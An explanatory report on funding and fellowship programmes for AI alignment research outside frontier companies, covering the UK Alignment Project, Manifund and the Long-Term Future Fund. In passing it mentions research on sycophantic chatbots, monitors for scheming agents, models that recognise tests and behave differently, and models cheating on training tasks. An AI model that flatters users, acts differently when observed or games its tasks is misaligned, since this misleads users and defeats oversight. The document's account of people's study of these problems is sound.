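# Funding and collaborative programmes for AI alignment research outside frontier companies

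## What keeps people outside frontier companies from doing alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human oversight. Much of it happens inside frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Outside researchers are everyone else who does it, including professors and students, staff of nonprofits and government institutes, and people working alone on a grant or on savings. Over the past few years, governments, charities and the companies themselves have set up funds, fellowships, prizes and shared computers for outside researchers. How much these schemes can achieve depends on what outside researchers lack.

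### What one experiment takes

A modest experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user who is wrong, might begin with a researcher asking a model 1,000 factual questions. The researcher then asks them all again, each time adding that the user believes a particular wrong answer, and counts how often the model switches from the right answer to that one. If it switches 300 times, the user's remark may have changed what the model computes as the answer, or the model may still represent the right answer internally but give the wrong one. To find out which, the researcher records the numbers passing through the model's layers while it responds and tries to recover the right answer from them. Finally, the researcher retrains the model on examples of polite disagreement and repeats the test with new questions.

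This work takes one or two people several months, and they need an income in the meantime. For the question-and-answer part, they only need to send text to a company's model through an interface and pay a small fee for each reply. Reading the model's internal activity requires its weights (the trained parameters), which in practice means using an open-weight model, one that anybody can download. Retraining requires compute, or processing power, which researchers usually rent by the hour on specialised chips, and a first attempt seldom works.

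The researcher also needs guidance. An experienced colleague would ask whether the model is flattering the user or reasonably treating the user's belief as evidence, and would suggest a control in which a stranger holds the wrong belief. Without that advice, a beginner can lose two months. The researcher's institution also has to permit the work. A university's lawyers or security staff may forbid sending data to a company even after the company has granted free access, a problem known as the authorization gap.

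### Where the shortages are

The most obvious obstacle is pay. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million (in 2015 dollars), while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Moves from universities to industry sped up after 2017, led by young researchers. These figures cover AI researchers in general, but people trained in alignment research can usually do better-paid AI research too. No grant discussed in this field closes a gap that large, but a grant can make the outside job livable.

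Access to models is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the experiment. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote in July 2026 that universities are essentially unable to reach the state-of-the-art systems that grew out of their own research, and that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total. Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that researchers should not have to choose between independence and relevance. This overstates the problem for the sycophancy study, because the researcher can pay for answers from a leading model and download a weaker one to examine its internals. The complaint applies when a study needs the internals of a leading model, a model that its maker has not released, or a training run on the scale of the companies' own.

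Then there are jobs and mentors. The best-known argument that the field wastes people comes from Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written soon after Hobbhahn had started one, Apollo Research. Hobbhahn guessed that the supply of suitable people exceeded the available places by a factor of 2 to 20. The low figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, the high one those who could do so within half a year if they had decent mentorship. The basis was Apollo's own unfinished hiring round and the sight of good candidates failing elsewhere, and the essay admits its bias. Still, the comments beneath it supply cases. A machine-learning engineer who had led a team, and had spent about $10,000 a week on training runs, described a year and a half of solitary alignment work and rejections from many organisations. (The essay then led this person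 to a job.)

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) starts from the view that access to technical talent is the bottleneck, and that few organisations beyond some companies and academic groups can do difficult alignment work quickly. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite view above if the people in short supply are those who can work unsupervised or supervise others. Each mentor who doesn't take part leaves several beginners without a place, and Hobbhahn reports that many capable mentors have full-time jobs at large companies, with compute, good colleagues and a big salary, and see little appeal in teaching newcomers.

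Even when money is available, it can go unspent because funders lack people to assess proposals. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then the senior officer for technical AI safety grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied to Hobbhahn's essay that the foundation wanted to spend more in the area. But Cotra was the only person there working mainly on technical research grants, had no team yet, and had avoided open calls because there would be no time to read the applications. New organisations also faced a higher bar than individuals who wanted a grant for training. Staffing has no doubt changed since, but a fund still needs people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and such people could often be doing the research themselves.

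### How many people do this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most recent count by organisation. It lists 67 active organisations in technical AI safety, a slightly wider category than alignment research, and estimates their staff at 604 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. Roughly 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

Of the 604 people, about 90 work at frontier companies, 136 in university groups, 51 in government (all but one at the UK's AI Security Institute) and 327 at nonprofits, at startups or on their own. On this count, 85% of the field works outside the frontier companies. Some of those people do little research of their own, since 50 of the 327 work at MATS and Apart Research, which exist largely to help others do it.

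The company figure is the least reliable part. McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. Readers found the totals for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small, and one put Google DeepMind's team above 40, compared with 30 in the table. A much larger count appeared in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which complained about how few company staff work on safety. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives the count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, while McAleese's estimate was 15.

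Hiring in the intervening months cannot explain a thirteenfold difference. Most of it must come from different definitions of safety, which can include content moderation, policy and attempts to break a product before release. The column's counting method is not public. Replacing McAleese's figure for the same firms with the 373 would raise the companies' share of the field from 15% to about 42%. The true share for alignment research is probably between the two, which leaves outsiders in the majority by headcount, though they surely have nowhere near a majority of the compute or money.

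### Why outside research might be worth paying for

Employees of frontier companies study products that their employers need to sell. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an essay by a fund that makes grants to outsiders and so has a stake in the question, argues that companies have reason to play down catastrophic risks, overrate their ability to handle them and prefer solutions that suit them financially. It also argues that companies favour research on their own large models and neglect alignment theory, resistance to adversarial inputs and close study of the internals of small models. The essay is undated but was written shortly after the companies announced a joint $10 million safety fund in 2023, so its list of neglected methods may be out of date.

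*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while work on ethics and bias came to be done only by academics. The topics that Strauss and colleagues consider most dangerous once a model is in use, including persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial advice, made up 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones, so academics had done little to fill the gap. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to outsiders' lack of data, since only the companies hold the logs of what users ask, the reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests.

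Outsiders can also say unwelcome things with less to lose, since a professor who criticises a frontier company keeps the professorship. Insiders do speak up. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. A few weeks later, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt within their companies. Coxon, however, gave up his job and whatever access came with it.

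The professor has less of that freedom when the experiments run on the company's model. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic was criticised in 2026 for a policy that could silently degrade a product's responses when a user seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy. The episode is still a concern for anyone running experiments through an interface, because their results may reflect a change they cannot see.

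Perhaps the most persuasive support comes from OpenAI, itself a frontier company. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published with its gift to the government-led Alignment Project, concedes that the companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. It adds that today's dominant methods might not work for more capable systems. If they don't, the valuable research will be whatever did not depend on them, and a company has little reason to plan for that possibility.

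### Why it might not be enough

OpenAI raises the main objection in the same statement, which says that some alignment research depends on frontier models and a great deal of compute, and is often difficult for independent researchers to do. OpenAI adds that much safety work has to be closely tied to building and releasing the models. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim seems plausible. For example, if sycophancy takes a different form in a much larger model, a careful study of a small one may describe a problem that no longer matters.

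Researchers at frontier companies also have better tools. Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that these researchers use models months ahead of the public ones, and that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. An outside researcher who starts on the same idea at the same time may therefore finish later.

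How much limited access to frontier models hinders outside researchers depends on whether findings from models they can inspect also hold for models they cannot. This hardly matters for a theorem about oversight, but it is almost decisive for an experiment on how one particular model behaves, so funders have to judge each project separately.

The other objection is that a new outside organisation might tie up talented researchers who would achieve more on a frontier company's safety team. Hobbhahn replies that staff of a small organisation can leave whenever they like, and that the large companies can tempt them with more money, status, compute and mentorship. He argues that the choice should belong to the researchers, many of whom don't currently have it because every existing organisation has turned them down. Some of those would otherwise take jobs making AI more capable. On this view,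 little would be lost by funding new organisations, even if more than half of them fail.

This argument seems right for the rejected applicants but much weaker for whoever leads them. A new group needs at least one person who can set a research direction, and Hobbhahn says in the same essay that the big companies typically hire people with that experience. Taking such a person away from a company has a downside. Hobbhahn's answer is that less experienced people can learn to lead by doing it, perhaps starting with replications. That may well be true, but it makes the early output less certain. One commenter worried instead that having many small organisations increases the chances of leaking information and of accidentally advancing AI capabilities.

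A harsher version of the objection is that a few exceptional people produce most of the value and will find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn doubts that anyone can identify these people in advance, and notes that the argument would justify a field of any size.

### What would count as success

Suppose a charity's programme allocates $40,000 to the sycophancy researcher, who publishes a paper and a set of test questions. Anyone can look up the sum, but the charity can't tell from it, or from what the researcher published, what its money changed. If the researcher would otherwise have run the same study a year later on a university grant, the money made the study happen a year earlier. If another donor would have given the same sum, the money mostly freed that donor's funds for something else. The programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without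 it, and nobody observes it directly because the second outcome never takes place.

Programmes that choose their participants can appear to help them find jobs even when they have no effect. For example, a fellowship (a fixed-term, usually paid research placement with a mentor) might draw 1,000 applicants. A hundred are strong and have an 80% chance of finding an alignment job within a year, whatever they do in the meantime. The other 900 have a 10% chance. If the fellowship takes 50 people, 40 of them strong, and teaches them nothing, about 66% of its fellows would still be expected to find alignment jobs within a year, compared with about 14% of rejected applicants.

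| Group | People | Strong candidates | Found a job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 50 | 40 | 33 | 66% |
| All rejected applicants | 950 | 60 | 137 | 14% |
| The 50 who came closest to getting in | 50 | 40 | 33 | 66% |

The fellowship has no effect on whether its fellows find jobs in the field, even though it can truthfully report that two thirds of them did, more than four times the rate among the applicants it rejected. The whole difference arises because the programme chose people who would have done well anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed out would show this if the two groups were equally good. In practice the near misses will tend to be a little weaker, so even this comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would give a better estimate. Asking fellows what they would have done otherwise is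 cheaper than either method, but it relies on their guesses, often given in a survey from the organisation that paid them.

Placement rates can also make an effective programme look bad. If a second fellowship takes 50 of the weaker applicants and raises their chance of a job from 10% to 30%, fifteen find jobs, ten of them because of the programme. Yet its 30% placement rate makes it look less than half as good as the useless fellowship.

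The fellowship may not have added ten researchers to the field. If employers had a fixed number of posts to fill, the ten took jobs that would have gone to other people. In that case, the fellowship changed who does alignment research but not how much gets done, unless the new hires are better at it than the people they displaced.

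## The Alignment Project: a government-led fund with company and charity money

Fellowships prepare people to compete for research posts. A grant can create a post by funding a university or nonprofit to employ someone for a specified project. Under an open call, anyone eligible can propose the project.

### Earlier open calls

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first large open call for AI safety research in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk. It gave about $7 million to 37 projects, including attempts to have machines learn what people want by watching them, and studies of autonomous weapons and AI's economic effects. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy provided $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which paid university researchers to find ways to show that a machine learning system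 will stay within safety limits. That December OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for academics, nonprofits and individuals. The grants funded research on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and on how to interpret what happens inside a model.

The AI Safety Fund, the joint fund that frontier companies announced in 2023, has paid for a wider mix of work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the fund, listed 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They had received more than $5 million between them for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. Apollo Research's grant was for alignment research, to build monitors that catch a scheming agent without looking inside the model, while the California Institute of Technology's was for detecting biological threats, which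 falls outside alignment.

### What the Alignment Project offers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Ministers announced over £15 million for it in the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first backers included Canadian and British public research bodies, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government institute were among the backers that joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million.

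These are large sums for the field. Transformer, an AI policy publication, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is the largest charitable funder in the area and Transformer's own main funder. The British fund started at about $20 million, but this was still much less than the £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a single programme at ARIA, the UK's agency for speculative research.

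A grant is worth between £50,000 and £1 million and covers all eligible costs, mainly salaries. Projects can also get advice from the institute's researchers and credits for cloud computing, of which Amazon pledged up to £5 million. Companies can apply too, but the institute said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they may instead be offered venture capital, which is money from an investor in return for a share of the company.

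The fund addresses shortages of pay, compute and experienced guidance. It does less to improve access to frontier models, because credits don't give researchers access to internals that a model's developer keeps private.

The rules favour people who already have an employer. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. This excludes most PhD students from leading a project, though a grant can pay them to work on one. Independent researchers may apply and are usually paired with an organisation that manages the money. The institute told people hoping to change careers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered research in the field, and it does not pay for training.

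The institute pays grants monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. A university can easily cover its costs until the money arrives, but a two-person nonprofit with a £300,000 grant for one year would have to find about £25,000 for the first month. The institute can agree to make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

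Applicants first submitted an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers required each proposal to pass on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* left only one week between the deadline and the results.

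The institute shortlisted 101 proposals. Each applicant then had three or four weeks with a Research Sponsor, an expert who advised on the scope, methods, risks and budget of the full proposal. Research Sponsors also did the first-round reviewing, but they were not on the panel that assessed the full proposals, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may start to argue for it. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects in eight countries.

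At most 12.6% of applicants reached the shortlist, and 59% of those on it won a grant. Overall, at most 7.5% succeeded. (The first and last figures are upper limits because the institute has said only that it had "800+" applications.)

Nearly all the rejections therefore came at the first stage, based on a short form, and those applicants received no individual feedback. Sponsors spent their time on applicants who already had a better than even chance of success. That is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but an economist with a good idea and a poor grasp of what alignment researchers need could easily have been rejected before anyone had a chance to help.

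The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get grants could help show how much of the funded research would have happened anyway, since they passed the same first test as the winners and had the same kind of help. If most of them did their projects with other money, the 60 grants probably changed less than they appear to have.

The institute could also have asked applicants at the start whether their research would happen without its funding. Its smaller Challenge Fund, described in *Grants*, is for research that would not happen otherwise. None of the Alignment Project's five criteria requires this, so a strong team could score just as well if it already had other funding offers.

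### Was the £27 million awarded or only available?

Official accounts differ on how much the fund has awarded. In February 2026, ministers said that £27 million was "now available" and that a second round would open in the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), which suggests that some money was still unspent. By August, the institute said on the project's website (*The Alignment Project*) that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. Former members of the team that ran the fund put the figure at £30 million, which may just be rounded up.

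The later statement is probably more accurate. OpenAI said its £5.6 million would increase the number of vetted projects that could be funded "in the current round", so at least that part of the new money was meant for the first set of grants. Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, well within the permitted range.

Some grants were far smaller. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced $165,000 each for two of its researchers for one year, with an option to extend for a second. If those are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth about £90,000. The money came through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which shows that the Alignment Project is more a group of funders than a single fund. The funders choose from a shared set of applications and sign their own agreements.

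The coalition appears to have committed about £27 million in round one, but it had not paid out that much by then because grantees receive their money monthly. It is unclear whether the total includes Amazon's credits, which cost Amazon less to provide than their list price.

### What the grants pay for

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the project addresses the problem that a model trained on web pages absorbs lies and opinions along with facts. LawZero wants to track where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can distinguish "someone on a forum wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe". In the other part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. LawZero trains the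 checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping that it will have no aims of its own to hide.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute's rules require reviewers to take conflicts of interest into account, and nothing suggests that Bengio had a say in this award. But the institute should have mentioned the advisory role in its announcement, which names Bengio as LawZero's founder.

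Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that starts from their field, mechanism and information design, which deals with setting rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. In an auction, for example, the seller can't see what a painting is worth to each bidder but can choose rules that make it in each bidder's interest to bid honestly. With an AI system, the missing information might be what the system will do when nobody is checking.

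Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time. They are also studying what they call memory design. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, whereas an employer cannot make staff forget an inspection. A system with no record of earlier inspections might be less able to predict the next one, but it might also be worse at its tasks. The economists hope to describe such trade-offs precisely enough to be useful to developers and governments.

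Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the training algorithm. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it makes few errors, but many settings achieve that, and it is hard to predict which one the usual algorithms will reach. Two models could do equally well on all their training examples and behave differently in a new situation. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether predicting the outcome of training makes it possible to steer models away from simple, misaligned solutions.

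### Did the fund bring in new people?

The project explicitly aimed to attract researchers from other disciplines. In its official call, *The Alignment Project*, the government invited researchers who might never have considered alignment. The institute arranged the research questions by discipline so that specialists could go straight to those in a familiar field. In its launch post, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

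The institute says that the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Its announcement does not give the number of grantees who had worked on alignment before, and the projects' subjects do not show this.

The institute or the grantees' own institutions have publicised eight projects, which give a partial answer. Two of the grants went to groups already working on AI safety. These are LawZero and a team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, whose three leaders already ran groups working on safe or aligned AI. The Tübingen team's two-year grant pays for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when they are being tested, and whether they behave differently when they can.

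The other six have leaders from economics, physics, statistics or operations research. Four of these are the economists' project, the Stanford training project and the two Amii grants, one of which applies statistical tools for rare events to failures that ordinary testing misses. The remaining two involve Stanford's department of management science and engineering, which described them in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. In one, Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. In the other, the statistician John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

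Six out of eight is at best an upper limit for this small group, since a statistician may well have published on alignment before. The sample is also skewed, because the institute chose three of the eight to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and another safety grant to an established safety group is less newsworthy. The claim that the fund drew in other disciplines seems true, but putting a percentage on it would require checking what all 60 teams had published before July 2025.

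The newcomers to alignment are also already established in other fields. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at two of the world's best-known universities. This follows from the rules, which call for a record of delivering research and exclude training costs. The fund seems well suited to persuading a successful professor to spend a year on a different problem, but not to helping the machine-learning engineer who had worked alone on alignment for a year and a half.

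Persuading a tenured economist to work on alignment might be worth a lot. The economist would have been paid and productive anyway, so the grant mainly changes what they and a few younger colleagues work on. Its value depends largely on whether they stay in the field after the money runs out. If they go back to studying auctions, the grant will have produced only a handful of papers, but it will have achieved considerably more if their students write dissertations on alignment. It will take several years to find out which happened.

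### Companies paying for independent research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all support this fund, which is awkward because frontier companies have a commercial interest in what safety research finds. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough to pay for 12 average-sized projects.

The companies also have ties to the fund's advisers. Transformer pointed out that Zico Kolter, a member of the advisory board, is also on the board of OpenAI. The AI Security Institute lists another adviser, Sydney Levine, as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. The application rules also allow each funder to review and score proposals by its own criteria.

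OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process. This is believable for the first round because the institute published its priorities in July 2025 and planned to make its decisions that November, and the government did not announce OpenAI's gift until February 2026. OpenAI also says a large pool of proposals had already been through expert review by then.

That assurance covers only OpenAI and one funding round. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the beginning, and any backer can decide not to give again. A fund that hopes for another £5.6 million has a reason to avoid annoying the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. The institute also told applicants that any restrictions on publication would be decided case by case, depending on the funder, and that projects backed by venture capital might have to consider commercially sensitive information.

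The choice of projects gives some reassurance. If the Tübingen team finds that models behave better when they recognise a test, that would cast doubt on safety tests the companies rely on. No company trying to protect its reputation would be keen to commission that study. But the British government is paying for it, so it is better evidence that the government is independent than that the companies will tolerate research that could embarrass them.

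On balance, the mixed fund looks better than either alternative. Without OpenAI's contribution, there would presumably have been fewer grants. If OpenAI had given the money away itself, as it did with the Fast Grants, it would have chosen the recipients. The arrangement is weakest where a company chooses from the list itself and sets its own terms. Researchers offered such a grant would do well to agree on their right to publish before accepting it.

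### Research with human participants

A second criticism is that calls like this one favour technical work. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies that collect data directly from people. The sycophancy experiment described earlier needs no participants, but a study of whether people make worse decisions after a chatbot agrees with them would need them.

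Respondents in every discipline valued human research more than they practised it. Bo and colleagues asked them to rate what held them back on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4. Lack of time ranked first with an average of 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. One interviewee had fully planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

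Bo and colleagues conclude that funders should allow for the higher costs of human studies. They add that a funding call whose wording emphasises technical topics can discourage researchers from proposing human studies. They name the Alignment Project and OpenAI's Fast Grants as examples.

The cost comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on two people's estimates, and the lower one almost certainly leaves out a researcher's salary, the main expense in most computational work. The Alignment Project could also afford the study that did not go ahead, which would have cost $300,000 (roughly £225,000), half the project's average grant. The institute told applicants that it welcomed non-technical proposals, and the advisory board includes a cognitive scientist, Marcelo Mattar.

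The point about wording is harder to dismiss. A researcher who reads a call about preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions may reasonably decide that interviews with users are out of place and not apply. The fund's statistics can't capture this. The schedule may also put people off. Most projects last between 6 and 24 months, with one year as the default, and a study with human participants has to fit ethical approval and recruitment into that time. The institute said it would handle delays over ethical approval case by case.

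There is a decent argument for the existing balance, however. The survey also asked how useful human and non-human methods would be for four specific risks. The preference for human methods was weaker for harms further in the future, and weaker among technical researchers than among those who study AI's place in society. Bo and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups partly to bias and unfamiliarity. Favouring human methods less for distant harms may simply be sensible, since no one can run a trial on how people supervise a system that does not exist yet. Much of the research the Alignment Project funds concerns such systems.

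The sample is also probably biased in favour of research with human participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one multidisciplinary conference, and acknowledge that the people who agreed to an interview probably already favoured such research. Even so, their proposed remedy would be easy to adopt. Funders could include in a future call one or two questions that only a study of people can answer, and state that the budget may cover participants.

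### The second round

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. In March, in a notice on *Our priority research areas*, the institute was still telling researchers to expect it. By August the institute was saying that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

During the year, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team left to start Resolution, a nonprofit laboratory. Neither side has publicly linked this to the missing round, but a connection is plausible because the fund needs a lot of expert time. If each of the 101 shortlisted applicants took half a day of a sponsor's time per week for four weeks, sponsors spent about 200 working days on that stage alone. After the awards, grantees typically have a monthly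 call with their sponsor, so 60 projects require up to 60 calls a month from those who remain.

Money could be the explanation instead. If the first round used the whole £27 million, a second would have needed new contributions from the coalition. Either way, the AI Security Institute was still working on alignment in October 2026, when it was advertising for someone to lead a line of work in its alignment department.

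A regular call for proposals is more useful to outside researchers than a one-off. Applicants rejected in 2025 were told they could revise their proposals and try again, and some will have spent months doing so. A university department deciding whether to hire in alignment needs to know that grants will still be available in three years. Earlier funders have been no more reliable. OpenAI, for example, dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the Fast Grants.

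Few of the projects can have finished yet. The Tübingen grant runs for two years, and the Amii grants can be extended to two. The institute's August summary of the first round covers the funding and the number of projects but includes no findings. The Tübingen team has promised to release its benchmarks, training recipes and code openly, so other researchers will be able to check its work.

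## Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund: spreading grant decisions among many people

Someone who wants $30,000 to leave a software job and try alignment research for four months would have had little chance with the Alignment Project, which favoured established researchers. Such a small request can take as long to judge as a professor's, because the applicant may have no papers to read and no university to vouch for them, and telling an unusual idea from a confused one takes some expertise. A fund with few staff soon runs out of time for this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), a small programme run by a blog funded 42 of its 654 applicants, and turned down some of the others because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable.

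Two organisations have tried to involve more people in grant decisions. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives individuals their own budgets for making grants, which is called regranting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators to value the same applications and combines their valuations with an algorithm.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017 until August 2026, people seeking small grants for unusual projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The fund considered grants from $1,000 to $500,000, according to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime LTFF and EAIF only*, and most of its managers had other jobs. A typical grant in EA Funds' *December 2021* grant report was $50,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research, which the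 managers passed to a private donor to pay. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimated that $1 million paid for about 10 person-years of work, divided between independent researchers and people changing careers.

*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how the fund's managers could still settle a $923,150 round by voting independently and then discussing it. Applications later rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to Bergal (2023), who chaired the fund. At three hours each, 90 applications would take 270 hours a month, nearly two full-time jobs. The median response time was nevertheless 29 days.

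Managers had to use shortcuts. One explained in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they compared each application with a grant only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much, they asked whether three such grants would do more good. This is quick, but it depends entirely on the manager's sense of what such a grant achieves.

It is hard to say how good that sense was. When money became scarcer at the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard, and Bergal calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. But her calculation only compares the managers' ratings with one another, and none of those ratings was based on what the grantees went on to do. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the fund's closure, attributes the fund's track record mostly to particular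 people's judgement and gives no count of what grantees produced.

The same announcement says that a shortage of hours was not the main problem. Its author thinks the field more badly needs people who notice important things others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become one because it leaves little time for research or building an organisation. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Grants to individuals and companies, often the ones the author was most excited about, created legal work and risk for the charity far out of proportion to their size.

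A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened with about $1 million and accepts applications at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The fund has a new team and no track record yet, which matters to donors who relied on its predecessor. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 its own fund had followed the recommendations of just two organisations in this area, through the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund at Longview Philanthropy, both of which are closing.

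### How regranting works on Manifund

Regranting fully applies the preference for working experts expressed in the closing announcement. A regrantor usually has another job in the field, and can make a grant without a committee's agreement.

Each regrantor on Manifund starts with a personal budget for the year. Projects appear on the site with a description and a funding request, sometimes because a regrantor sought them out. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote of the largest recipient, "I asked Forethought to apply." A regrantor who wants to fund a project offers a sum and normally explains why in a public comment. Others can add money, and an early offer may be deliberately small, to get a project started. Manifund's staff must approve the project before the money goes out.

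According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026. The average was about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project. The average Alignment Project grant is about 39 times as large as the average Manifund grant.

Grant sizes varied widely. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants, and the median grant was between $6,000 and $7,000. Seventeen grants were for less than $1,000, including $900 for a student to present interpretability work at a leading machine-learning conference and $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo. At the other end, five regrantors, including Nanda, who contributed $200,000, gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

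The student's $900 request shows the benefit of regranting better than Forethought's does. A central fund could easily have handled Forethought, an established organisation asking for a substantial sum. Spending three hours at $100 an hour to review the student's request would add a third to its cost, whereas someone who already knows the area can decide in minutes.

### How much of the money reached alignment research

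Manifund's regrantors may support almost anything, and they do. Sorting the 146 grants by project title gives a rough picture of the 2025 cycle.

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alignment research and the software for it | $290,000 |
| Neighbouring technical work, such as tests of cyberattack skills | $410,000 |
| Films, journalism, blogging and explainers about AI | $330,000 |
| Forethought's research on strategy | $365,000 |
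| Everything else | $590,000 |

About 15% of the money went to alignment research, strictly defined. Those grants include $19,000 for a study of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data, and $8,000 for ways to stop models cheating on their training tasks. The share rises to about 35% if related technical work is included. That broader category is defined generously and includes $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, and $80,000 for work on how AI systems should treat agents they can never communicate with.

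"Everything else" covers training programmes, help for donors, websites, buildings and some projects unrelated to AI. The unrelated projects included work on organ donation, an experiment on needing less sleep and videos about free speech in Britain. Regrantors gave more to media about AI than to alignment research in the strict sense, and one film about people gradually losing control to machines received $100,000. Manifund doesn't promise to fund only alignment, so these grants aren't a misuse of the money. However, counting the whole $5.1 million as support for alignment research probably overstates that support several times over.

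Newcomers are harder to count because project titles rarely show who is behind the work. About $80,000, or 4%, went to projects whose titles mention a career change, career support, or attending or presenting at a conference. Some of those recipients may already have been experienced, and some of the other projects surely involved newcomers.

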